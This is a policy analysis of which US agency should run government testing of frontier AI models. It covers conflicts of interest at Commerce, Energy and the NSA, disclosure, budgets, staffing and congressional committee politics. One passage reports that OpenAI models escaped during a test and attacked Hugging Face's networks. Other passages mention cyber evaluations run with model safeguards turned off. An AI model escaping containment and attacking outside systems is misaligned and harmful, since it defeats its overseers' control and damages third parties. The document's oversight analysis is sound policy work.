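The Commerce Department's duty to promote American business affects how it presents test results. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick credited Trump's policy for a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. The evaluation may be sound, but a secretary who uses the center's favorable results to advertise American models has a reason to withhold unfavorable ones.

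The Energy Department is a customer of the companies whose models it would test. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to work on its Genesis Mission. Its scientists want early access to the best models, and an unfavorable test report could damage its relationships with the companies or force one of its laboratories to stop using a model mid-project. The conflict of interest is weaker for nuclear tests because NNSA exists partly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and answers to a different under secretary from the one who leads Genesis.

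The NSA's conflict of interest is harder to judge from outside. The agency defends networks and exploits flaws in foreign ones, so it may want to keep a flaw secret. In December it was weighing sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Such restrictions could keep dangerous methods away from China, but they could also leave the NSA with fewer competitors at breaking codes and the public with fewer researchers looking for weak ones. The NSA might adopt the same rule for either reason, and if its explanation were classified, outsiders could not tell which motive had prevailed.

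A new regulator would have no products to promote and no foreign networks to spy on, but it could come to depend on the companies it supervises. Without a new agency, oversight could be even closer to industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for AI safety and security. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers. Accounting is a less encouraging precedent, because American auditors largely policed themselves until 2002, when Congress created a separate board to inspect them after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

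Of these conflicts, the NSA's makes it hardest for outsiders to correct a mistake. If Commerce or Energy published a report that was too lenient on an American model, independent testers could challenge it once the model was on sale, but they can't challenge a finding that the NSA never discloses.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

People who want to separate testing from promotion often cite the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law had the AEC encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and also decide whether the plants were safe enough to license. This dual role affected what the AEC told the public. A study it published in 1957 estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s its scientists reworked the estimate for larger reactors and got up to 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not release that work until 1973.

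In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and another agency, which soon became part of the Energy Department, got the research and the weapons laboratories. Critics of the AEC's conflict of interest had pushed for the split, but so had officials who wanted a stronger energy research agency after the 1973 oil embargo.

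The AEC's scientists produced an honest estimate, but its leaders kept it from the public for years. The most useful lesson for AI from this history is that a capable testing staff is not enough if the leaders who promote an industry also control publication.

The split is weaker evidence that Commerce should give up testing. Unlike the AEC, which licensed reactors, CAISI licenses nothing, so a lenient AI test does not automatically put a dangerous model on the market. The comparison fits the FRONTIER Act better, because that bill would let the Secretary of Commerce, who also promotes American technology, decide whether to restrict a model. Congress also left some of the technical work with the promoters. The new commission bought research from the Energy Department's laboratories, but the department did not decide which reactors could operate.

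Congress separated the regulator from the promoters of nuclear power, but this did not guarantee its independence either. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived among the regulators, many of whom had come from the AEC. The separation also did not protect the regulator from the president. Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025.

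### Who would learn of a bad result

The existing programs and the main proposals differ in who must receive the findings:

| Program | Developer | Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce center's tests of unreleased models | Gets feedback under its agreement | No report required by the agreements | No publication promised |
| NSA's classified cyber assessments (EO 14409) | Gets results "as appropriate" | No unclassified report required | No publication required |
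| Energy program (S. 2938, proposed) | Gets a formal report | Gets a yearly summary | No publication required |
| Commerce center under OpenAI's plan (proposed) | Gets the findings | Can read what the developer publishes | Developer publishes the findings and its response |

Hickok points out that EO 14409 gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, and gives the public no way to get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and courts or journalists can examine the records later. The comparison is fair, although an attacker can learn more from a report on hacking than from a crash test. She also says foreign governments are unlikely to trust a certificate from the NSA.

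AI testers could balance secrecy and openness by adapting a practice from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw often gives the maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing. The testers could tell the developer and other affected companies at once, then publish the model's name, the type of danger and the developer's response after a set delay. They could keep dangerous technical details secret for longer. Officials who wanted more secrecy would then have to justify it for each report.

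### Outside assessors for the NSA's process

The NSA helps set the classified standard for a covered frontier model, and its director decides which models meet it. In an October 2026 plan by Mingyan Liu, the Federation of American Scientists proposes having the Defense Department assign each evaluation to one of its federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), so that someone other than the NSA runs the tests before the director decides. The plan names four suitable centers.

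The developer would give the assigned center access to its model. The center would test the model on isolated, secure computers against the government's benchmark, keep the logs and code, and write a classified report. For each standard, it would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA director would then make the decision. The plan borrows this division of responsibility from FedRAMP, the government's program for checking the security of cloud services, in which outside assessors test the services and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk.

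The main benefit would be a record made outside the NSA. If the director overruled a center's findings, an investigator could later compare those findings with the director's decision. Developers might also have more confidence that the government was treating them alike. The plan includes a rough estimate that 38 to 58 full-time staff could handle the work, starting with perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations a year.

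But these centers are more independent of AI companies than of the government. They depend on federal sponsors for funding, and their reports would go to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. One of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has long done research for the NSA, which would make it an awkward choice to check the agency's work. Liu concedes that the centers "are not perfectly insulated" and that the GAO has raised concerns about weak oversight, noncompetitive contracts and work that strays beyond a center's purpose. The plan also doesn't require publishing the findings, even in summary.

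The choice of sponsor matters as much as the type of organization. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC for the Commerce Department. It would support export promotion, export controls and trade negotiations, in addition to its other technical work. If that laboratory also tested American models, it would have much the same conflict of interest as the department.

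Liu's plan for trusted partners, the organizations that get a covered model early, would do more for openness. NIST would take public comments and then publish the qualifications, such as a clear role in protecting critical infrastructure and enough security to keep the model safe. Partners would have to keep records of how they used the model. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative shows why published qualifications are needed. CISA started it in 2021 mainly with large technology companies, and the agency's own advisers later urged it to explain how others could join. Published rules would make it harder to reward political friends with early access, and writing them requires no classified information.

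### Reports to Congress and inspectors general

Classified briefings let lawmakers ask about dangers that officials can't discuss in public. But a senator who hears something alarming can't easily check it with outside experts. Even when a senator speaks up, the public learns little, as the dispute over what Mythos did to the government's classified networks shows. Congress could require both a full classified report and a public count of the models tested, the serious problems found and the releases delayed at the government's request. Secret programs can publish such counts, as intelligence officials have done every year since 2014 for some kinds of surveillance.

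Even without names, a public total would show whether the private rejections of models that VandeHei reported were rare, and a sudden increase would give Congress a reason to ask for the names.

Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, could check whether a political official had changed a finding. They can demand an agency's records and interview staff in confidence. The Commerce Department's inspector general investigated the hurricane statement and published a critical report in July 2020, ten months after the storm. An investigation that slow would come too late to stop the release of a dangerous model, but officials might behave better if they expected investigators to read their messages later.

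Inspectors general need protection too. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The Secretary of Defense can also block some audits on national-security grounds, though he must tell Congress. An inspector general is therefore a useful second check, but a poor substitute for a law requiring the testers to send their findings directly to Congress.

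### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a civilian body that works with intelligence agencies and still publishes. The British government set it up in 2023 in its science and technology department. It is not a regulator, and developers give it access to their models voluntarily. Its partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

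The institute shares some of the Commerce center's problems. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, and its department also promotes the AI industry. On the same day in February 2025, the department renamed the institute and announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

UK AISI has nonetheless become more open. In May 2024 it published test results for five models, identified only by colors. Late that year it published tests with its American counterpart and named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved. In July 2026 it shared cyber results for two named Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and released the Kimi K3 assessment with CAISI.

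The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much a public report on hacking can disclose. The model completed the whole attack on a mock network in one of ten attempts. Four closed-weight models already on sale had also completed it, the best in seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI disclosed that nobody was defending the network, that its designers had deliberately left a way through it, and that the testers had turned off the American models' safeguards. A bank's security staff can use this to judge how soon they need better defenses, and other researchers can judge how far to trust the result.

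The British example does not show that a government tester would publish over a developer's objections. The three models the British institute named in July 2026 were Chinese, with weights that were already public or soon would be, so the reports did not risk its access to unreleased American models. British ministers also have less to lose than American officials from bad news about American products, and they could order the institute to stop publishing, much as American officials did with CAISI. But working with GCHQ has not stopped the institute from naming models, reporting how well they attack networks and explaining the limits of its tests. CAISI could do the same for American models already on sale without a new law, if the White House allowed it.

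## Money, staff and computing power

The Commerce testing center had at most $10 million to spend in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 through September 2026), less than 1% of NIST's budget. Supporters of the Energy Department or the NSA can fairly ask why such a small office should lead when much larger agencies could do the work. The center's supporters can answer that Congress could enlarge it cheaply. Who is right depends on how much testing costs and how quickly a better-funded center could hire people to do it.

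### What Congress gives the center

The March 2024 spending law allowed the center up to $10 million, and the limit was the same two years later. Federal Budget IQ quotes the lawmakers' instructions for fiscal 2026, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of that for the center. NIST could therefore follow the instructions and still spend less than $10 million on the center.

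In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $27 million for the center in fiscal 2027, up from a base of $11 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Two NIST officials put the request at $28 million in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), probably because they included an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists that adjustment separately.

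| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | $1,157.0M | $1,847.1M | $854.0M | $1,299.8M | Gates and Szakal |
| NIST, without earmarks | $1,157.0M | $1,183.9M | $854.0M | $1,025.2M | Gates and Szakal |
| All AI work at NIST | $51.0M | $56.0M | $73.0M | Not listed | NIST |
| Full-time staff on all AI work | 67 | 82 | 111 | Not listed | NIST |
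| The testing center | Not listed | Up to $10M | $27M | Not listed | Federal Budget IQ; NIST |

The staff figures cover everyone at NIST who works on AI. NIST's submission has no separate headcount for the center, but the center must have had fewer than 82 full-time staff in 2026.

NIST's total budget can be misleading because it includes earmarks, money that lawmakers direct to particular local projects. Earmarks made up $663 million of the $1.847 billion for 2026. Without them, NIST's budget rose by about 2%, and the part that pays for its own laboratories fell slightly. The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the total as a rejection of President Trump's proposed cuts.

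Trump's 2027 budget request would more than double the center's funding while cutting funding for the rest of NIST. NIST's biotechnology funding would drop from $57.4 million to $38 million. That could hurt AI testing, because the center needs biologists, and none of the 34 new posts in the request has a biologist's or chemist's title. Five of the posts are for AI evaluation scientists and two are for cyberattack specialists.

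The House bill would give NIST more than Trump asked for, but the extra money is mostly for earmarks and for a manufacturing program he wants to end. The bill includes $725.4 million for the laboratory account that funds the center, slightly less than his request. The center could still get its increase, but only by taking money from other laboratory work.

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1 without a final budget. A stopgap law was keeping agencies open until December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The Senate's version, the Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still a committee draft on November 12. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's spending and forbid new projects, so the center has probably had to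 wait to fill most of the new posts.

### Authorized and appropriated money

Congress funds programs in two steps. It first passes an authorization, which creates a program and states how much it may receive, and then an appropriation, which lets the agency spend money from the Treasury. The agency can't spend anything on the program without an appropriation, which can be much smaller than the amount authorized. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

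A bill can authorize money for the center without providing it. On June 25 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice what Congress allowed for 2026 but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027.

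Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the center's many duties. He proposed $100 million a year instead, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. A cap would matter as much as the money, because a larger budget is of limited use if the center cannot hire more testers.

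Senator Blackburn's draft, which has no new money for its Energy Department testing program, shows the same problem.

### Larger budgets elsewhere

Every other candidate looks rich beside the center, but most of the available figures cover whole agencies.

| Body | Money | What it pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's Office of Science | $8.25 billion in fiscal 2026; $7.14 billion requested for 2027 | Research in physics, biology and other sciences; large computers | Department's 2027 budget request |
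| NNSA | About $24 billion in fiscal 2024 | Nuclear weapons, nonproliferation, submarine reactors | 2024 spending law |
| NSA | $10.8 billion requested for fiscal 2013 | Spying and network defense | Edward Snowden's leak |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year as of 2025 | Testing, safety research, grants to outside scientists | The institute's website |
| US accounting oversight board | $68 million in 2003, its first year of operation | Setting up a regulator and inspecting auditors | The board's budget |

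The Office of Science figures are research budgets from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The department does not publish a total for testing frontier models, and its AI projects do not provide a testing budget either. A 2025 budget law gave the department $150 million for AI models that serve science. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science across several agencies. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the $5 billion is for research awards, data and facilities. The department could not spend this money on testing chatbots without giving up some of that research.

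The Energy Department's computers are a more direct advantage. El Capitan, at the Livermore laboratory, cost about $600 million and topped the November 2024 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, at 1.7 billion billion calculations a second. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration uses it for classified weapons work, so a test for nuclear knowledge could run there in principle. But weapons scientists already compete for time on it. Its chips also come from AMD, so a developer that built its model for chips from Nvidia or Google might have to rewrite software before testing it there.

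The NSA's budget is secret, and a leaked figure from 13 years ago is a poor guide to what it can spend now. The government publishes a total budget for its national intelligence agencies, $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, but not each agency's share. The size of the NSA's AI Security Center is not public either. If the agency underfunded testing to pay for spying, outsiders could not tell from a published budget.

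The British institute is the closest comparison because it does similar work. Its £66 million was worth nearly $90 million in 2025, more than eight times the American center's ceiling, though Britain's economic output is about an eighth of America's. The institute also had over 100 technical staff. Part of the difference reflects its larger research program.

A new regulator would cost more than any of the testing programs, because it would need lawyers, inspectors and investigators as well as scientists. The accounting board's first-year budget was about $120 million in today's dollars, and the board planned to spend about 50% more in its second year. Budgets at established regulators vary widely. In fiscal 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission had about $151 million, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about $944 million, most of it from fees on the companies it regulates. Senator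 Sanders and Representative Casar give no cost for their proposed department in their summary, but its budget could be closer to the nuclear commission's.

### An order without new money

EO 14409 gave the NSA, Treasury and CISA new work in June 2026 but no new funds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves it unclear what resources are available for building the benchmark. Treasury had not requested 2027 money for the clearinghouse it was supposed to set up within 30 days. The lack of new funds is partly because an executive order cannot appropriate money, but the administration could have asked Congress for more.

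The order's nearest substitute was to give the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, until August 1 to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through the U.S. Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into government.

CISA was the agency least able to take on extra work. About 1,000 employees, roughly a third of its staff, had left by September, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). The Brennan Center reports that the administration forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. However, in *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026), Government Executive expected Congress to change the budget proposal significantly.

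Staff losses have already led CISA to scale back its help to the operators of critical infrastructure it is supposed to warn, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Three House Democrats have proposed a law that would make CISA work out what staff it needs, much as the military services do. That would be useful, but it would not replace the staff CISA has lost.

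### Hiring testers and keeping leaders

Most of the new technical posts in the center's request would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer jobs at more than $300,000 before stock. Some people will accept less for public service or for access to unreleased models, and the British institute has hired well on government pay. But the center competes for staff with the companies whose models it tests, and testers become more valuable to those companies as they learn to find weaknesses in frontier models.

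Hiring is also slow. The government took about 100 days on average to fill a job in fiscal 2023. A top-secret clearance took a further 243 days on average in early fiscal 2025, according to the Defense Department's clearance agency. A scientist who applied in January might therefore not see classified test results until December. By then, developers could have replaced the models the scientist was hired to test. Interim clearances can shorten the wait but do not cover all types of classified information.

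This delay is the best practical argument for the NSA and the national laboratories, which can reassign staff who already have clearances. The advantage is smaller for testing biological and loss-of-control risks, where new employees could start unclassified work immediately.

All of the agencies have had turnover at the top, regardless of their funding. The Commerce center lost two directors in 2026 and now has to share its leader, Arvind Raman, with NIST. Raman is a mechanical engineer whom the Senate confirmed as head of NIST in May. Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and the agency had an acting chief until General Rudd took over in 2026. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His nominee, Michael LoSapio, the security chief at the software company Palantir, was due at a confirmation hearing on November 19.

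The NSA has a permanent director again and has largely avoided deep staff cuts, so it is the most stable of the three for now. An acting leader can keep tests running but will find it harder to sign long contracts, persuade good scientists to move, or defend a budget in Congress.

### What one round of testing takes

No agency has published the cost of testing one frontier model for every major hazard. A rough estimate is possible from NIST's figures and a few assumptions:

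- **Staff.** One round needs 24 people: six for cyber, five for biology and chemistry, four for loss of control, three for nuclear and radiological risks, four engineers to run the model, and two managers.
- **Time.** The team spends one week preparing, four testing and one finishing the report. The four weeks of testing fit the 30-day window in EO 14409.
- **Demand.** The five developers with Commerce agreements each release two major models a year, which makes ten rounds.
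- **Other work.** Each person works 46 weeks a year and spends half of them building new tests, because models soon outgrow the old ones.

One round takes 24 people six weeks, or 144 staff-weeks, so ten rounds a year take 1,440 staff-weeks. Since each person has 23 weeks a year for testing, the program needs about 63 people, eight of them nuclear specialists whom NNSA would have to supply. That is about six staff-years per round. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for classified cyber testing implies about two to two and a half staff-years per evaluation. The higher figure is plausible for a round that covers several hazards and includes the time to develop new tests.

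In NIST's request, salary and benefits come to about $203,000 for each additional full-time worker, so 63 people would cost nearly $13 million a year. Staff account for about a third of the requested increase, and contracts, equipment and other expenses make up the rest. If the same proportion held for the larger program, it would cost about $40 million a year, or $4 million a round.

Computing is the most uncertain expense. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 tasks, let it try each one ten times, and repeat the whole set with its safeguards off. If each attempt uses a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the round uses 20 billion. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $200,000, or $2 million for ten rounds. Long attacks on mock networks could use ten times as many tokens, which would raise the total to $20 million, most of the program's non-staff budget. However,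 developers might provide the computing free as part of their agreements.

Testing on classified computers would require separate hardware. If a large model needed 200 advanced chips at $40,000 each, the chips would cost $8 million, not counting the secure building and the power supply. By comparison, the El Capitan supercomputer has more than 43,000 processors.

At $4 million a round, the center's 2026 ceiling would pay for two full rounds, with a little left over. Obernolte's $20 million would pay for five, his withdrawn $100 million for 25, and the administration's $27 million for six or seven. These are upper limits, because the center also has to write standards and study foreign models. It had still finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so most were probably narrower than the round described here or relied on borrowed staff.

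The center's small budget is a better reason to increase its funding than to replace it. Raising the budget from $10 million to $40 million would cost less than half a percent of what the Office of Science spends in a year. Congress has had since 2024 to find the money and hasn't, and a program inside a larger agency could borrow staff in a lean year. These are serious objections, but a larger agency can also take staff away from testing when its main mission is short of people, and Congress would have to pay for the testers in any department.

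For the next year or so, a shortage of staff will limit testing more than a shortage of money. The NSA could probably handle the cyber part of ten rounds already, since that would take only about 16 of the 63 people, but it would have to borrow or hire specialists for the other hazards. The Energy Department could assemble most of a full team soonest, though it would need outside help with commercial agents and loss of control, and its laboratories charge for overhead as well as salaries. The Commerce center could run a few full rounds now and perhaps ten a year once it had hired and cleared enough staff, which would probably take until 2028 even if Congress approved the money this winter. A new regulator would have to start even later unless it paid the other agencies to do its testing.

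## How congressional committees shape the choice

Congress would have to pass a law to make any of these testing programs permanent, and most bills must first get through a committee. An authorizing committee writes the laws that create and direct an agency, while appropriators decide how much the agency can spend each year. Different committees oversee the Commerce center, the Energy Department and the NSA. A lawmaker's choice of agency therefore affects which colleagues can advance the bill or let it die.

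Recent AI bills are evidence that committee leaders can stop a program, even one in an agency they oversee. The bills are weaker evidence for the common suspicion that committees favor the agencies they oversee because a bigger agency makes its overseers more important.

### How a bill reaches a committee

Under Senate rules, a bill goes to the committee responsible for its main subject. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, usually decides which committee that is. Two committees can share a bill only if every senator consents or the leaders of both parties jointly propose it, so most bills go to one.

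In the House, the Speaker names a primary committee for a bill, also on a parliamentarian's advice, and can add others to consider the parts in their jurisdiction. For example, an AI bill that Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in September 2025 went to the Science Committee and 11 others, according to congress.wiki (2025), which lists no progress since.

Sponsors can influence which committees receive a bill by how they word it. A bill that amends the law governing NIST will probably go to the committees that oversee NIST, while one that bans companies from selling a model looks more like a regulation of commerce.

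The committee's chair then decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The chair has no deadline. Chairs can also limit what members propose. At a House Science Committee markup in June 2026, Representative Luz Rivas said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centers if she offered an amendment, Roll Call reported.

Lawmakers can bypass a committee chair, but it is hard. In the House, 218 members must sign a petition to force a bill out of committee. A senator can have a bill placed directly on the Senate's calendar, but the majority leader still decides whether to bring it up.

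### The committees behind each candidate

The table follows House and Senate rules on jurisdiction. The last column lists the appropriations subcommittee, which has the same name in both chambers.

| Candidate | Senate authorizers | House authorizers | Appropriations subcommittee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce center, in NIST | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Justice, Science |
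| Energy's civilian laboratories | Energy and Natural Resources | Science; Energy and Commerce for the department's general management | Energy and Water Development |
| NNSA | Armed Services | Armed Services | Energy and Water Development |
| NSA | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services | Defense |
| CISA, the NSA's partner under EO 14409 | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
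| New regulator inside Commerce | Commerce | Energy and Commerce | Probably Commerce, Justice, Science |
| New cabinet department | Commerce, or Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which handles reorganizations of the executive branch | Probably Energy and Commerce, with Oversight and Government Reform | None yet |

One Senate committee chair could advance a bill that combined government testing with binding rules, but the same bill would need cooperation from two chairs in the House. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees NIST and also writes rules for interstate commerce. In the House, the Science Committee oversees NIST, while the Energy and Commerce Committee handles most business regulation.

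Commerce's export-control bureau, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, answers to still other committees, Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. Lawmakers who want to replace the bureau's improvised power over AI models with a proper regulator may therefore have to deal with committees that have little to do with AI testing.

Appropriations subcommittees group the agencies differently than the authorizing committees do. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* leaves nuclear weapons programs to other bills, so NNSA and the NSA share an authorizing committee but compete for money in different subcommittees. Each subcommittee has a fixed total to divide, so the Commerce center competes with NASA and the FBI, while an NSA testing program would compete with ships and missiles. But a $40 million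 testing program would be less than 0.004% of the Senate's defense spending bill, which comes to about $1.07 trillion. A program shared among Commerce, Energy, the NSA and CISA would need money from four subcommittees, and a cut by any one of them could leave a gap in the testing.

### An Energy bill in the Commerce Committee

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) would put testing in the Energy Department, but the U.S. Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, perhaps because the parliamentarian saw regulating companies as its predominant subject. That reading is reasonable because the bill's duties and fines fall on developers whose systems are "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", while the Energy Department would run the program those developers must join.

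As a result, the committee that regularly questions Energy officials about their laboratories had no formal say on whether the department should take on the work. Commerce Committee members had to consider giving another department work much like that of the testing center they oversaw. Their chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, also prefers light regulation. The same month Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, he introduced one that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

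Committee loyalty doesn't explain the sponsors' choice of agency either. Hawley and Blumenthal had worked on AI from a subcommittee of Judiciary, which oversees neither the Energy Department nor NIST. A bill designed to give Judiciary control would have relied on the courts. Hawley introduced a bill of that kind the same week with Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, to let people sue developers over harmful AI products.

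### One House plan becomes two bills

The June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan covered both government testing and regulation, so it fell under both the House Science Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The two parts then moved separately.

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25 for Obernolte's bill, which would put the Commerce center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported more money for the center but wanted to settle the amount in a way that would not endanger the bill later.

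The regulatory part returned in July as the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors had developed the act as part of the broader June plan, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). On July 23 the House referred the bill primarily to the Energy and Commerce Committee and additionally to the Science Committee.

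Committee jurisdiction may help explain why the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the center or NIST. With NIST in a separate bill, the Science Committee could act on the center without waiting for Energy and Commerce, which would have main responsibility for the regulatory bill. The six sponsors have not given this reason, but each sits on one of the two committees and would know their jurisdictions well. But if only one bill passes, Congress could create a regulator with no government testers, or put the testers into law without anyone to act on their results.

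The split also protected the center from a fight over state laws. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called that a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte's bill on the center got through committee without that dispute. The FRONTIER Act did face it, because the act would still keep states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* explains.

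Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed in August for a September markup. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he also wanted to add explicit rules for containing models, after OpenAI's models escaped during a test and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither committee appears to have marked up the bill by early December.

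A bill that clears committee may not get a vote by the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### Senators from laboratory states

The TEST AI Act would direct NIST and the Energy Department to set up a joint pilot program of testbeds, which are shared facilities for developing and refining ways to evaluate AI systems. A working group would develop standards for reliability, security, privacy and bias. The bill's main aim is to ensure that federal agencies use trustworthy AI systems, so it would not create a pre-deployment testing program for frontier models. It would, however, give the two agencies a legal basis for sharing staff and equipment.

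When the bill's sponsors introduced an earlier version in 2023, they explained why it paired NIST with the Department of Energy. NIST knew how to manage AI risks, and Energy had "the strongest technical expertise in AI" in the government, according to the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*. The sponsors also wrote that only Energy had the computing power and data to build and test advanced systems. That overstated the case for Energy, since testing takes far less computing power than training.

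Home-state interests explain the sponsors' support at least as well as their committees do. Four of the five introduced the 2025 version while leading the Senate National Labs Caucus, according to the Office of Senator Jim Risch's *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025). All four represent states with national laboratories:

- Jim Risch, Idaho: Idaho National Laboratory, which he praised in announcing the bill
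- Ben Ray Luján, New Mexico: Los Alamos and Sandia
- Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee: Oak Ridge
- Dick Durbin, Illinois: Argonne and Fermilab

Luján and Blackburn also sit on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, so a joint program suits them both as committee members and as senators from laboratory states. Blackburn's March 2026 draft went further by giving each agency its own program. Support from laboratory states is a reason to check the sponsors' claims about the laboratories against past performance, though it doesn't make the laboratories bad testers.

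### Do committees favor their own agencies?

The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 is the clearest supporting example. Senator Joe Manchin, then chair of the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, introduced it with Lisa Murkowski, another committee member, and the Senate referred it to their committee. The NSA's AI Security Center also fits the pattern, because Congress wrote it into law through the Intelligence Committees' annual bill.

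The House Science Committee's unanimous vote for the Commerce center is weaker evidence than the previous two examples, because the committee already oversees that agency and had no rival bill before it that would have given the job to the NSA. Bills are referred to committees by subject, so committees will usually vote on their own agencies, whatever their members think of the alternatives.

Several members of Congress have backed agencies their committees do not oversee. Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island chaired the Armed Services Committee in December 2024, when he and four colleagues proposed a new AI office in the Commerce Department. Defense One reported that Representative Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted both Commerce and the NSA to have a role. Senator Budd, who sits on both the Commerce and Armed Services committees, supported the NSA's role but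 asked the White House to let the Commerce center publish.

Cruz is the most important counterexample to the idea that lawmakers mainly want bigger agencies under their own committees. In 2024 Senate Commerce approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have put the center into law, and its supporters hoped to attach it to that year's defense bill. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reports that Cruz, then the committee's top Republican, was among a few Republican senators who pushed back, and that the act was left out of the defense bill. His views on regulation evidently mattered more to him than strengthening an agency his committee oversees.

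Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the committee in 2024, and Todd Young of Indiana reintroduced the bill in February 2026. The new version would authorize the center to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry and would create testbeds with the national laboratories. By then Cruz was chairman, so the bill needed his cooperation from the start.

A committee's jurisdiction is therefore a good guide to whose objections matter, though it doesn't reliably indicate which agency its members prefer. Supporters of the Commerce Department's center most need the backing of the Senate Commerce Committee, which also controls S. 2938, the main bill to assign testing to the Energy Department.

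### The annual defense bill

Sponsors can use the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to get around a slow committee. Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s, so sponsors try to attach bills to it that might never get their own floor vote. The Armed Services Committees write the NDAA, and their leaders usually avoid adding another committee's measure if that committee's leaders object.

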